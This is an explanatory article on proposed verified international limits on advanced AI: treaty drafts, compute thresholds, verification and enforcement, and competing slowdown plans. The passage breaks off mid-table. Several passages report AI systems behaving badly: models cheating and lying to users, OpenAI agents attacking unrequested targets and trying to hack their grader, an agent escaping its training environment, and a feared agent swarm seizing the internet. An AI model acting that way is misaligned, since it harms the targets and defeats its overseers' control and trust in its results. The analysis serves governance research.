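# Verified international limits on advanced AI capability: what they are for, when they are feasible and what they can guarantee

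## What a verified international limit on AI capability is

A verified international limit on AI capability is an agreement among states not to build AI systems above some level of ability, with a way for each state to check that the others are complying. The idea comes from arms control, where treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons pair a prohibition with inspections. No such limit on AI is in force as of December 2026. Researchers have drafted several, and the United States and China have started to talk about the risks of AI, but they have not agreed on any limit.

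The main drafts aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work, before its makers know how to control it. Because nobody can measure the capability of a system that does not exist yet, most drafts cap a measurable proxy for it, usually the amount of computation used in training.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out an early treaty text of this kind. The treaty would have banned the development, possession and use, civilian or military, of any AI system trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. By later estimates, the limit was less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, so the treaty would have outlawed a model already on sale. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence,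 published a longer draft in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft covers fifteen articles, framed as a bargain between the United States and China that other countries would join later. A third proposal, "Plan A", comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or modify the model.

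The arithmetic runs on specialised chips. Engineers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and often compare hardware with Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, a scale that GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass, would keep ten thousand H100s busy for about a month if they ran at 40 per cent of peak speed. Treaty drafters rely on chips more than on any other ingredient because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, unlike copies of a program, and because their supply chain is short. As MIRI points out, Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

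Restricting data would be a much less effective way to limit AI capability. Developers gather text, code and images from the internet, license more from publishers, pay specialists to write worked examples, and increasingly use existing models to generate training data for new ones. Much of this data is public, and copying it costs almost nothing.

Capability also depends on methods, which include the design of the network, the training procedure and the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together. Better methods let a developer reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed cap on computation becomes looser every year. Miotti accounted for this in the 2023 text by including a yearly conference to review the threshold, with the expectation that it would have to fall. MIRI's draft goes further and would restrict some of the research itself. Knowledge of methods is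 held by people as well as recorded in papers, so the staff of the leading developers are another possible point of control. A government can know who they are and where they work. They are also the most likely to notice a violation, and both drafts would protect whistleblowers.

Training usually begins with one very large run, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of its training data. The run occupies a big data centre for weeks or months and uses a lot of electricity. Because it has a definite start, the developer can ask for permission before it begins. Under MIRI's Article IV, a developer planning a run above a monitoring threshold would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computation, and would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. An international technical body would then monitor the run and could pause it.

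Post-training, the further training of an existing model, comes next. Developers teach the model to follow instructions, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to teach it to work through long problems. Post-training can add a lot of ability, and anyone who already has a model's weights can skip the large run and start from this stage. MIRI's draft therefore sets the ceiling for post-training at a tenth of the ceiling for training in general. Theft of weights matters to a treaty for the same reason, because a thief gets most of what the large run produced.

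The last stage is inference, the running of the finished model, which uses much the same chips as training. Giving a model more computation per question often improves its answers, and an owner with enough hardware can run thousands of copies at once, so a cap that covers only training still allows capability to grow through inference. States can also intervene at this stage. Miotti's text would have each state rehearse emergency plans, including one for cutting off access to a dangerous model already in use.

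### Rule, verification and enforcement

An agreement to limit AI needs a rule, verification and enforcement. The rule states what the parties may not do. Verification is how one party gets evidence that another is complying. Enforcement is whatever the parties do to prevent, stop or punish a violation. Distinguishing the three helps when reading a proposal or communiqué, because each can be present without the others and public discussion tends to focus on the rule.

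The 2023 draft treaty states its rule in full, including the number, but is much less complete on verification and enforcement. States would report the size and location of their own large concentrations of advanced chips. The draft requires this self-reporting to allow for the detection of secret facilities as well, but doesn't explain how. It leaves the protocol for admitting outside investigators, and the agency that would employ them, to later talks "in good faith". Each state undertakes to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, and suspected violations go to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto.

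Most of what MIRI added two years later is verification. The rule takes up four articles: a ban on developing superintelligence, the definitions and thresholds, the limits on training, and the restrictions on research. Five articles then deal with checking:

- States would move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities (Article V).
- The technical body would monitor chip factories and approve sales of advanced chips (Article VI).
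- Monitored facilities would have to be able to show that their chips were not doing prohibited work, or close (Article VII).
- Each state would set up or empower a domestic agency to document compliance with the research restrictions (Article IX).
- Any party could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice examination by neutral inspectors, and the two founding states would also keep watch with their own intelligence services (Article X).

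Two more articles cover enforcement. A state would have five days to answer an inquiry. A confirmed violation could lead to extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware or sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would allow narrow cyber or military action against a facility developing superintelligence.

### Why rivals need to check on each other

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have "professed the value of AI for global competition". AI companies face the same tension. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he also warned that Chinese firms might eventually pull ahead.

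A toy example illustrates the role of verification. Suppose a government scores the possible outcomes as follows: 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it builds while the other side holds back, 2 if both build, and 0 if it holds back while the other side builds. The numbers are invented, but their order describes a government that would prefer that nobody build superintelligence and is most afraid of being the only one to abstain. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the other side's restraint, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back therefore scores higher on average only if *p* is above two thirds.

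So a government can sincerely prefer mutual restraint and still build because it is only 60 per cent sure that its rival will comply. Verification can raise *p* by providing good evidence of compliance. It can also make the worst outcome less bad by giving early warning of cheating, so that the honest side can restart its own programme before it falls too far behind. If early warning raises the payoff of that outcome from 0 to 1, the confidence required drops from two thirds to one half. An imperfect inspection system can therefore be worth having if it gives warning in time.

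The problem is harder if a government values a lead so highly that building alone scores 5 instead of 3. Building is then its better choice whatever *p* is, even when the other side is certain to comply. Inspections alone cannot change that, so enforcement has to take away the violator's gain.

People disagree about which version fits Washington and Beijing. MIRI's case rests on the first version. It argues that nobody gains from a machine that escapes its makers' control, so a lead in building one is worth nothing. President Xi Jinping's statement at the September summit that AI must stay "always under human control" is compatible with this view. President Donald Trump told reporters the same month that "Whoever wins with AI wins", which fits the second version.

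### The official record in 2026

The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 directing federal agencies to adopt the new term. An official document with "super intelligence" in its title is therefore usually about AI in general, and its existence is not evidence that a government has taken a position on superintelligence in the sense that treaty drafters use.

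The US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue dates from Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and lists it seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two sides agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, to hold the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. But Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes this remark and reports that the United States had asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

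Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the United States and China expected to compare how they review advanced models before release and how they keep people responsible for oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the plan includes no commitment to slow development.

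The dialogue is known to have met once, before the summit that gave it its name. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It is less clear whether the November exchange took place. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date for it, and nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but press accounts of that meeting mention no separate session of the dialogue.

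The Shenzhen summit produced the phrase "minimum guardrails". Trump told NBC on 19 November that both leaders thought it good to have at least that much, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology. The most concrete commitment from the meeting was that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, which Bessent described the next day in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is not clear whether the leaders meant this as one of the guardrails. The commitment covers how armed forces use AI but does not limit how capable the AI may be, and Bessent described no way of checking compliance. In the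 same interview he called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is an agreement between the president and Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. No other state is involved. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have internal controls on their models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that tests those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The auditor is a form of verification, which the US-China documents lack. But the accord sets no level of capability at which a company must stop, and it creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters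 it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It is the only bill before a legislature that would impose a real ceiling on AI capability. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. If it did, US courts could enforce the ban at home, but the United States would still need a way to know what other countries were building.

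MIRI does not expect governments to agree to a treaty right away, and outlines steps towards one. In the first step, the two countries jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, and each begins to track its own chips. In the second, they open secure channels between senior officials, disclose some information about their most consequential systems, and warn each other before major training runs. They then negotiate verifiable limits on training. The incident channel agreed in September resembles part of the second step, but neither government's public account of what they agreed includes advance notice of training runs.

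## Choosing the purpose of the limit, and what it would not prevent

A government that wanted to go beyond an incident channel would first have to decide what a limit is for. People who favour slowing AI down use the same terms but disagree about the purpose. Some want to stop short of superintelligence for decades, while others want a few extra months between one model and the next. The purpose determines where the limit is set, how long it stays there, what inspectors need to see and what would justify raising it.

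### A halt until developers can build superintelligence safely

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasoning behind MIRI's draft. It starts from alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Training sets hundreds of billions of weights automatically, and no engineer can read a system's goals from them or write new goals into them. Models already cheat on tasks and lie to users against their developers' wishes. Developers can recover from that, but nobody could recover if a system able to disempower humanity failed in the same way. Many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent. Scher and colleagues argue that governments accept nothing close to that risk in other fields, such as nuclear power.

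The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a low ceiling chosen because nobody can predict the scale at which dangerous abilities will appear. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about four times as much compute to train R1, a model anyone can download, so the rule would keep new training runs below the scale of some models that are already public. The halt would have to begin before AI can automate AI research, cover every country, and last until the safety problem is solved, which could take decades. Its proponents think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They accept that the world would give up useful AI in the meantime and that the United States would give up its lead.

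Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who share MIRI's fears. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the value of a slowdown depends on the safety research people do during it. If researchers had stopped to study AI safety before the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, they might have had to throw away most of the work. The paper adds that a halt at a low level of capability would leave researchers without capable AI assistants, and that the problem may need hundreds or thousands of years of work at human speed.

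The same author puts the chance of a great future at 20 per cent with no slowdown, 50 per cent with a crude ten-year slowdown that makes no exceptions for safety research, and 95 per cent with a ten-year Plan A that goes well. These are one advocate's guesses, and the last assumes good execution, so they are weak evidence that Plan A is better than a halt. It is more telling that a critic of the crude halt still greatly prefers it to racing.

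Scher and colleagues doubt that the AI assistants would help. Early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, and stronger ones may be neither aligned nor controllable, so they call relying on them "an irresponsible gamble". The two sides disagree about whether an AI can be strong enough to do the research and still weak enough for people to control, and neither has evidence that would settle the question.

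### Pacing, so that safety work can keep up

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a much milder purpose in mind. In September, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to slow how fast models improve so that safety work has time to keep up. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei still thought a slowdown fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would press on while democracies held back.

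Two developments changed his mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work.

Amodei's case depends on researchers using the extra time to work on alignment. He thought the pause people called for in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

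This purpose calls for a limit on speed instead of a ceiling. Companies would go on training, and governments would control how quickly they could use each model to develop the next. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Inspectors could not check this rule by counting chips, because the same chips can run whichever model is doing the research. Amodei wants evaluators to have roughly the access of an employee because the rule has to be checked from inside the company.

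Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. The first reason is much weaker if a verified agreement also binds China, though Amodei stresses how hard it would be to verify compliance. The second reason points to a serious drawback of any long halt, which would delay those benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

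The third reason matters most, because Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports much of the proposed legislation but thinks it buys far too little time. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, whose model of AI progress gives these median estimates:

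- A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.
- The 14-day period that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, if the company kept it up throughout.
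- Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next large training run would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

All these figures are very uncertain, but Lifland's main argument does not depend on them. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and that the American lead over China is far shorter, so if the United States slowed down alone, it would use up its lead before the work was finished.

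Amodei's plan faces the same difficulty. He wants an extra year or two, but Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after about six months of an American pause. Amodei would keep export controls on chips, which might lengthen the lead, but they would have to lengthen it a lot. Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

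### Limits that loosen as safeguards improve

On the day of Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want a limit on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

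Altman and Brockman write that even if developers align AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If they are right, solving alignment would not be enough to justify lifting a limit. The parties would also need evidence that people could still follow what the system was doing and overrule it.

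They have a commercial reason to want the rule shared. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". A shared rule would impose that cost on its rivals too.

Downes (2026), a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That goes too far if the test of safeguards is real, since a threshold that nobody may pass without evidence restrains people even if it moves. But as Constantin reports, the post does not give the level of the first limit, name anyone who would check compliance, or set a penalty. A developer that judges its own evidence can pass whenever it likes. Governments would have to supply all three to turn the proposal into an international limit.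 Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

### A negotiated slowdown of many years

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, which the group describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

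*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, written by an outside reader, describes the plan's steps. The two countries declare their computing hardware, and the whole world stops training new models. After a long negotiation, training resumes under a regime called Total Research Transparency, in which frontier companies publish their algorithms but keep their models' weights secret. If one party dislikes a method another uses, they discuss it and may agree to ban it.

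Most of the progress then comes from adding chips, because states can guard chips more easily than ideas. Extra computing power also lets developers choose safer but less efficient methods. Many current models reason in written words, which people can monitor. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers might be more efficient, but nobody could read its reasoning. Under a verified deal, the parties could ban the unreadable method and use more chips to make up for the lost efficiency.

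The authors prefer this to a complete stop because they expect any deal to end, and they want the world to have learned as much as possible before the race restarts. They cite the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which collapsed after thirty years, and they think a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. Its author adds a chance of around 20 per cent that a covert project overtakes the parties to the deal or comes close enough to force them to act. The authors concede that a full stop is better for someone who expects the deal to last and expects more capable AI to add little to safety research.

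Plan A allows a great deal of capable AI, which is also its main weakness. A reader responding to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) doubted that millions of AI systems at the level of top human experts could work for years without producing superintelligence long before 2040. The reply was that AI research on legal hardware would be heavily regulated and completely open to view. That answer relies heavily on verification. Inspectors enforcing MIRI's halt mostly need to establish that nobody is carrying out large training runs, whereas under Plan A they would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden research inside data centres busy with both training and AI-run experiments.

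### What would remain if everyone complied

Even if every state kept to its agreement, models trained beforehand would still be running. MIRI's draft deliberately preserves access to them, and it puts most of its controls on training because controls on inference would be more invasive. According to Scher and colleagues, however, governments also have to control inference if someone has already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe when run, or that can do a substantial part of AI research.

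They wrote that in 2025, but by September 2026 Amodei said AI's ability to build its successors was the main reason for the recent acceleration. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet. If he is even roughly right, a treaty signed in 2027 would have to govern how owners run their existing models, which the 2025 draft is meant to avoid.

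Criminals and terrorists would keep whatever models they already had. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the AI Futures Project points out that anyone who holds a model's weights can easily remove this training. It recommends against publishing the weights of frontier models, partly because terrorists might use a very capable one to design biological weapons. A treaty can apply that rule to future models, but it has no practical way to recall files that people have already copied. The OpenAI incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it shows that a model below some future ceiling can cause an accident without a malicious user.

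Owners could also get more out of the models they were allowed to keep by spending more computation on inference or connecting the models to better tools. Scher and colleagues acknowledge early signs, beginning with OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, that large training runs may matter less than they did. Better methods would also increase what a permitted training run could achieve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would after five years achieve what took about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start (3^5 = 243). MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to stop gains from better methods. They would do less to stop a company from learning to use an old model well.

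Economic disruption would depend on how much AI the agreement allowed. Rodriguez and Cox note that in the *AI 2040* scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, even though the deal holds. As a remedy, *AI 2040* proposes a "Citizen's Dividend" paid to the public. MIRI's lower ceiling would presumably displace fewer workers, but it would also mean forgoing more of the benefits.

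The agreement would also give power to whoever ran it. In MIRI's version, an executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and the authorities would gather chips into monitored sites and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. To reduce the danger of abuse, they suggest shared control among states, narrowly defined authority and transparency. Their comparison is a good argument against having no agreement, but it helps less with choosing between a treaty with broad powers and one with narrow powers.

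If companies paced AI development themselves, they would hold this power instead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself. He points out that Amodei proposed his slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Plan A would make research public in the hope of avoiding a single powerful regulator. National regulators could then read each other's rules and align them, and new companies could enter the market without rediscovering their competitors' methods. But this openness also makes evasion easier. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that covert projects could use about 38 per cent of all capability progress under full research transparency. That figure drops to 7 per cent if outside auditors work in sealed facilities and can send out almost no information, but the share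 of safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world also drops, from 90 per cent to nothing. These numbers are rough guesses, but the secrecy that would protect a limit from cheats would also prevent the public from judging the people who administer it.

### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put these remaining harms at the centre of policy. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. If they are right, a plan that depends on keeping dangerous capabilities out of people's hands will eventually fail. Society would need defences that work no matter who has the models, such as more secure software for critical infrastructure and better preparation for engineered diseases. They want a broad set of defences that includes alignment, and they call resilience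 the most neglected part.

Their case also rests on the view that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. They think many AI chief executives ignore these bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing AI capability. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time. They object when protecting the status quo becomes a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

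Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, will be cheap to carry out and too difficult to defend against. Even where defenders would win in the end, attackers may have the new tools first. For instance, engineers might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but AI that can attack those systems will probably arrive before they finish. The AI Futures Project recommends substantial defences against biological weapons but regards prevention as much better protection.

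Kapoor and colleagues make a strong case for resilience against harms from models below the limit. A treaty can do little about a model already in circulation, while repaired software resists attacks from any model. Their case is weaker for a system that escapes its makers' control and keeps improving, because defenders would not know what to prepare for. They also expect capable models to stay widely available, but that depends partly on policy. If a few companies still make nearly all advanced chips when a treaty takes effect, governments will have some power to restrict availability, at least for models more capable than today's. A government can pursue both resilience and a limit, since the limit could provide the time that resilience needs.

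### Who may raise the limit, and on what evidence

MIRI's halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting it: a strong field of alignment research with a record of solving problems over several years, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add their own conditions, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power. Each condition would slow the return to development and give a party that wanted to resume one more point to dispute. The consensus condition is especially hard to apply because researchers cannot test a method on superintelligence before someone builds it.

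Scher and colleagues would require the consent of only a few parties, so that the council can change the rules quickly if, for example, a new training method suddenly makes the threshold too high. The same arrangement could let Washington and Beijing loosen the limit over the objections of countries that would share the consequences.

Amodei's waiting period would end automatically unless a government agency extended it. Unlike MIRI's draft, which requires someone to make the case for resuming, his proposal puts the burden of proof on those who want to wait longer. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block dangerous models through a well-defined administrative process that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

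Some supporters of Plan A have said in online discussion that the MIRI draft lacks a good exit plan. A defender of the draft replied that Plan A hardly has more of one. The draft sets up a body that can change the rules. That body could permit development once researchers produced credible safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to build or use. On this view, specifying the evidence now would be false precision, because the people making the decision will know much more.

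A supporter of Plan A answered that once such a body began approving development, the world would be back in something like Plan A. In that case the two plans differ mainly in what happens before the first approval. The supporter thought a safety case could be good enough if it showed that people could control a system, even without proof that the system was aligned. The supporter's larger complaint was that MIRI's halt would slow the research that any safety case depends on. The halt's defender expected governments to keep funding that research and to ask the international body for more computing power when an experiment needed it.

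Both sides in this exchange expected people to build superintelligence eventually, and MIRI's draft includes a procedure for ending the halt, so the charge that it provides no way out seems too strong. But the draft has no programme for producing the evidence that the procedure would require. Negotiators could partly fix this by reserving some monitored computing power for safety experiments from the first day and specifying who decides which experiments qualify.

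### Whether accumulated chips and ideas would cause a sudden jump

If the parties end a limit by agreement, they can raise it in small steps and stop if something goes wrong. They have no such control if it collapses, and everything that has accumulated under the limit becomes available at once.

Tom Davidson develops this objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The deal holds back software from about 2030 while the world keeps building chips. Total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two such steps, so if the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 5^2, or 25, times faster. A collapse in 2040, after four steps, would make it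 about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Banned methods would make the jump even larger, because companies would have published them and a violator could use them all almost immediately. As the decade went on, more companies and countries would also have enough hardware to try. Each might be tempted to go first for fear that another was about to.

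How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race was to begin with. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to cause extinction, speeding it up can hardly increase the risk. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 per cent, then the collapse of Plan A could be much more dangerous than never having had a deal.

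*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes that the extra chips could easily leave the world worse off than no slowdown at all. It proposes building the new data centres where a rival can reach them, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its own chips before the other side could seize them. Both would then fall back on reserves stored in advance, in proportions that reflect the balance of power before the deal. The paper calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

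Davidson doubts it would work. The parties would have to detect a violation and destroy the hardware almost at once, possibly while the violator was defending its sites, because a delay of even a few days could let the violator complete its intelligence explosion. They would also have to be willing to do it. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here it would also discourage the victim from punishing a violator, because China could not destroy American data centres without losing its own. China would also fall further behind. Davidson calculates that in 2040 it would have about half as much computing power as the United States under the deal, but only a tenth as much if both fell back on their reserves. The parties would also have to destroy chip factories and AI-run industry, or the violator could soon rebuild.

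His alternative is to freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly, which would leave much less to release if the deal failed. However, new methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and developers might have to rely sooner on models whose reasoning people cannot read. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with the freeze because it is easier to reverse. A state that has held back on chips can build more later, but few governments would agree to demolish data centres and factories on which their economies had come to depend.

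According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen's argument for building more data centres holds only if rapid scaling brings large benefits, verification is reliable, and the arrangement for destroying the chips is also reliable.

MIRI's draft would leave less to release, because it restricts research as well as training. But it lets existing chips keep running and lets factories make more under supervision. Scher and colleagues considered the objection that a country could break out quickly with hardware it already had. If the chips and factories were dismantled, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the more permissive rule because they thought governments were more likely to accept it, and because it lets people keep using existing AI.

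## Turning a capability limit into something that can be measured

Inspectors need something they can check, whether governments want a halt, a slower pace or a ceiling that moves with safeguards. A rule that bans AI above a certain level of ability is hard to check because ability varies by task. A model that proves hard theorems may still fail at an office task. Owners can also add to a model's ability after training, so a test of the model alone can miss much of what the finished system will do.

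A bigger problem is that by the time a test shows a model is dangerous, its owner may already have copied the weights. A cap would also give developers, who now compete for high scores, a reason to make their best models look weak.

The main candidates for a proxy for capability are the computation used in training, the speed of the computer cluster, how well the model predicts text, and scores on capability tests. A treaty could also limit how fast capability rises.

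### Training compute

Drafters favour training compute partly because a developer can calculate it before a run starts. For a standard language model the usual rule is:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight.

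Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Training one with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under MIRI's draft, the smaller run would need approval and monitoring, and the larger one would be illegal. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the calculation.

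Inspectors can also calculate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their working speed and the running time. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the larger run would use 6,000 H100s for about 30 days. If the developer declared that run but the site had run 12,000 chips at that speed all month, half of the computing would be unexplained. Compute is harder to misreport than most other proxies because inspectors can calculate it in two independent ways.

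Among models built with the same methods, more compute gives predictably better results, but compute is a worse guide to capability when methods differ. The rule above also covers only the tokens a model learns from. It leaves out the computation used to generate a model's many attempts at each problem in reinforcement learning, which can be a lot. It also misses the computation used when a developer has a large existing model write training data for a small one. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by capping post-training separately, at 10^23 FLOP.

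### Where the proposals draw the line

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying an AI agreement, some of which set a compute threshold. The table below covers MIRI's draft and three others, by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), Miotti and colleagues (2025) and Aguirre (2025).

| Training compute | Rule | Models near this scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI: approval and monitoring begin (also for clusters of 16 H100-equivalents) | |
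| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI: ban on post-training above this | |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI: ban on training above this | DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24) are above it |
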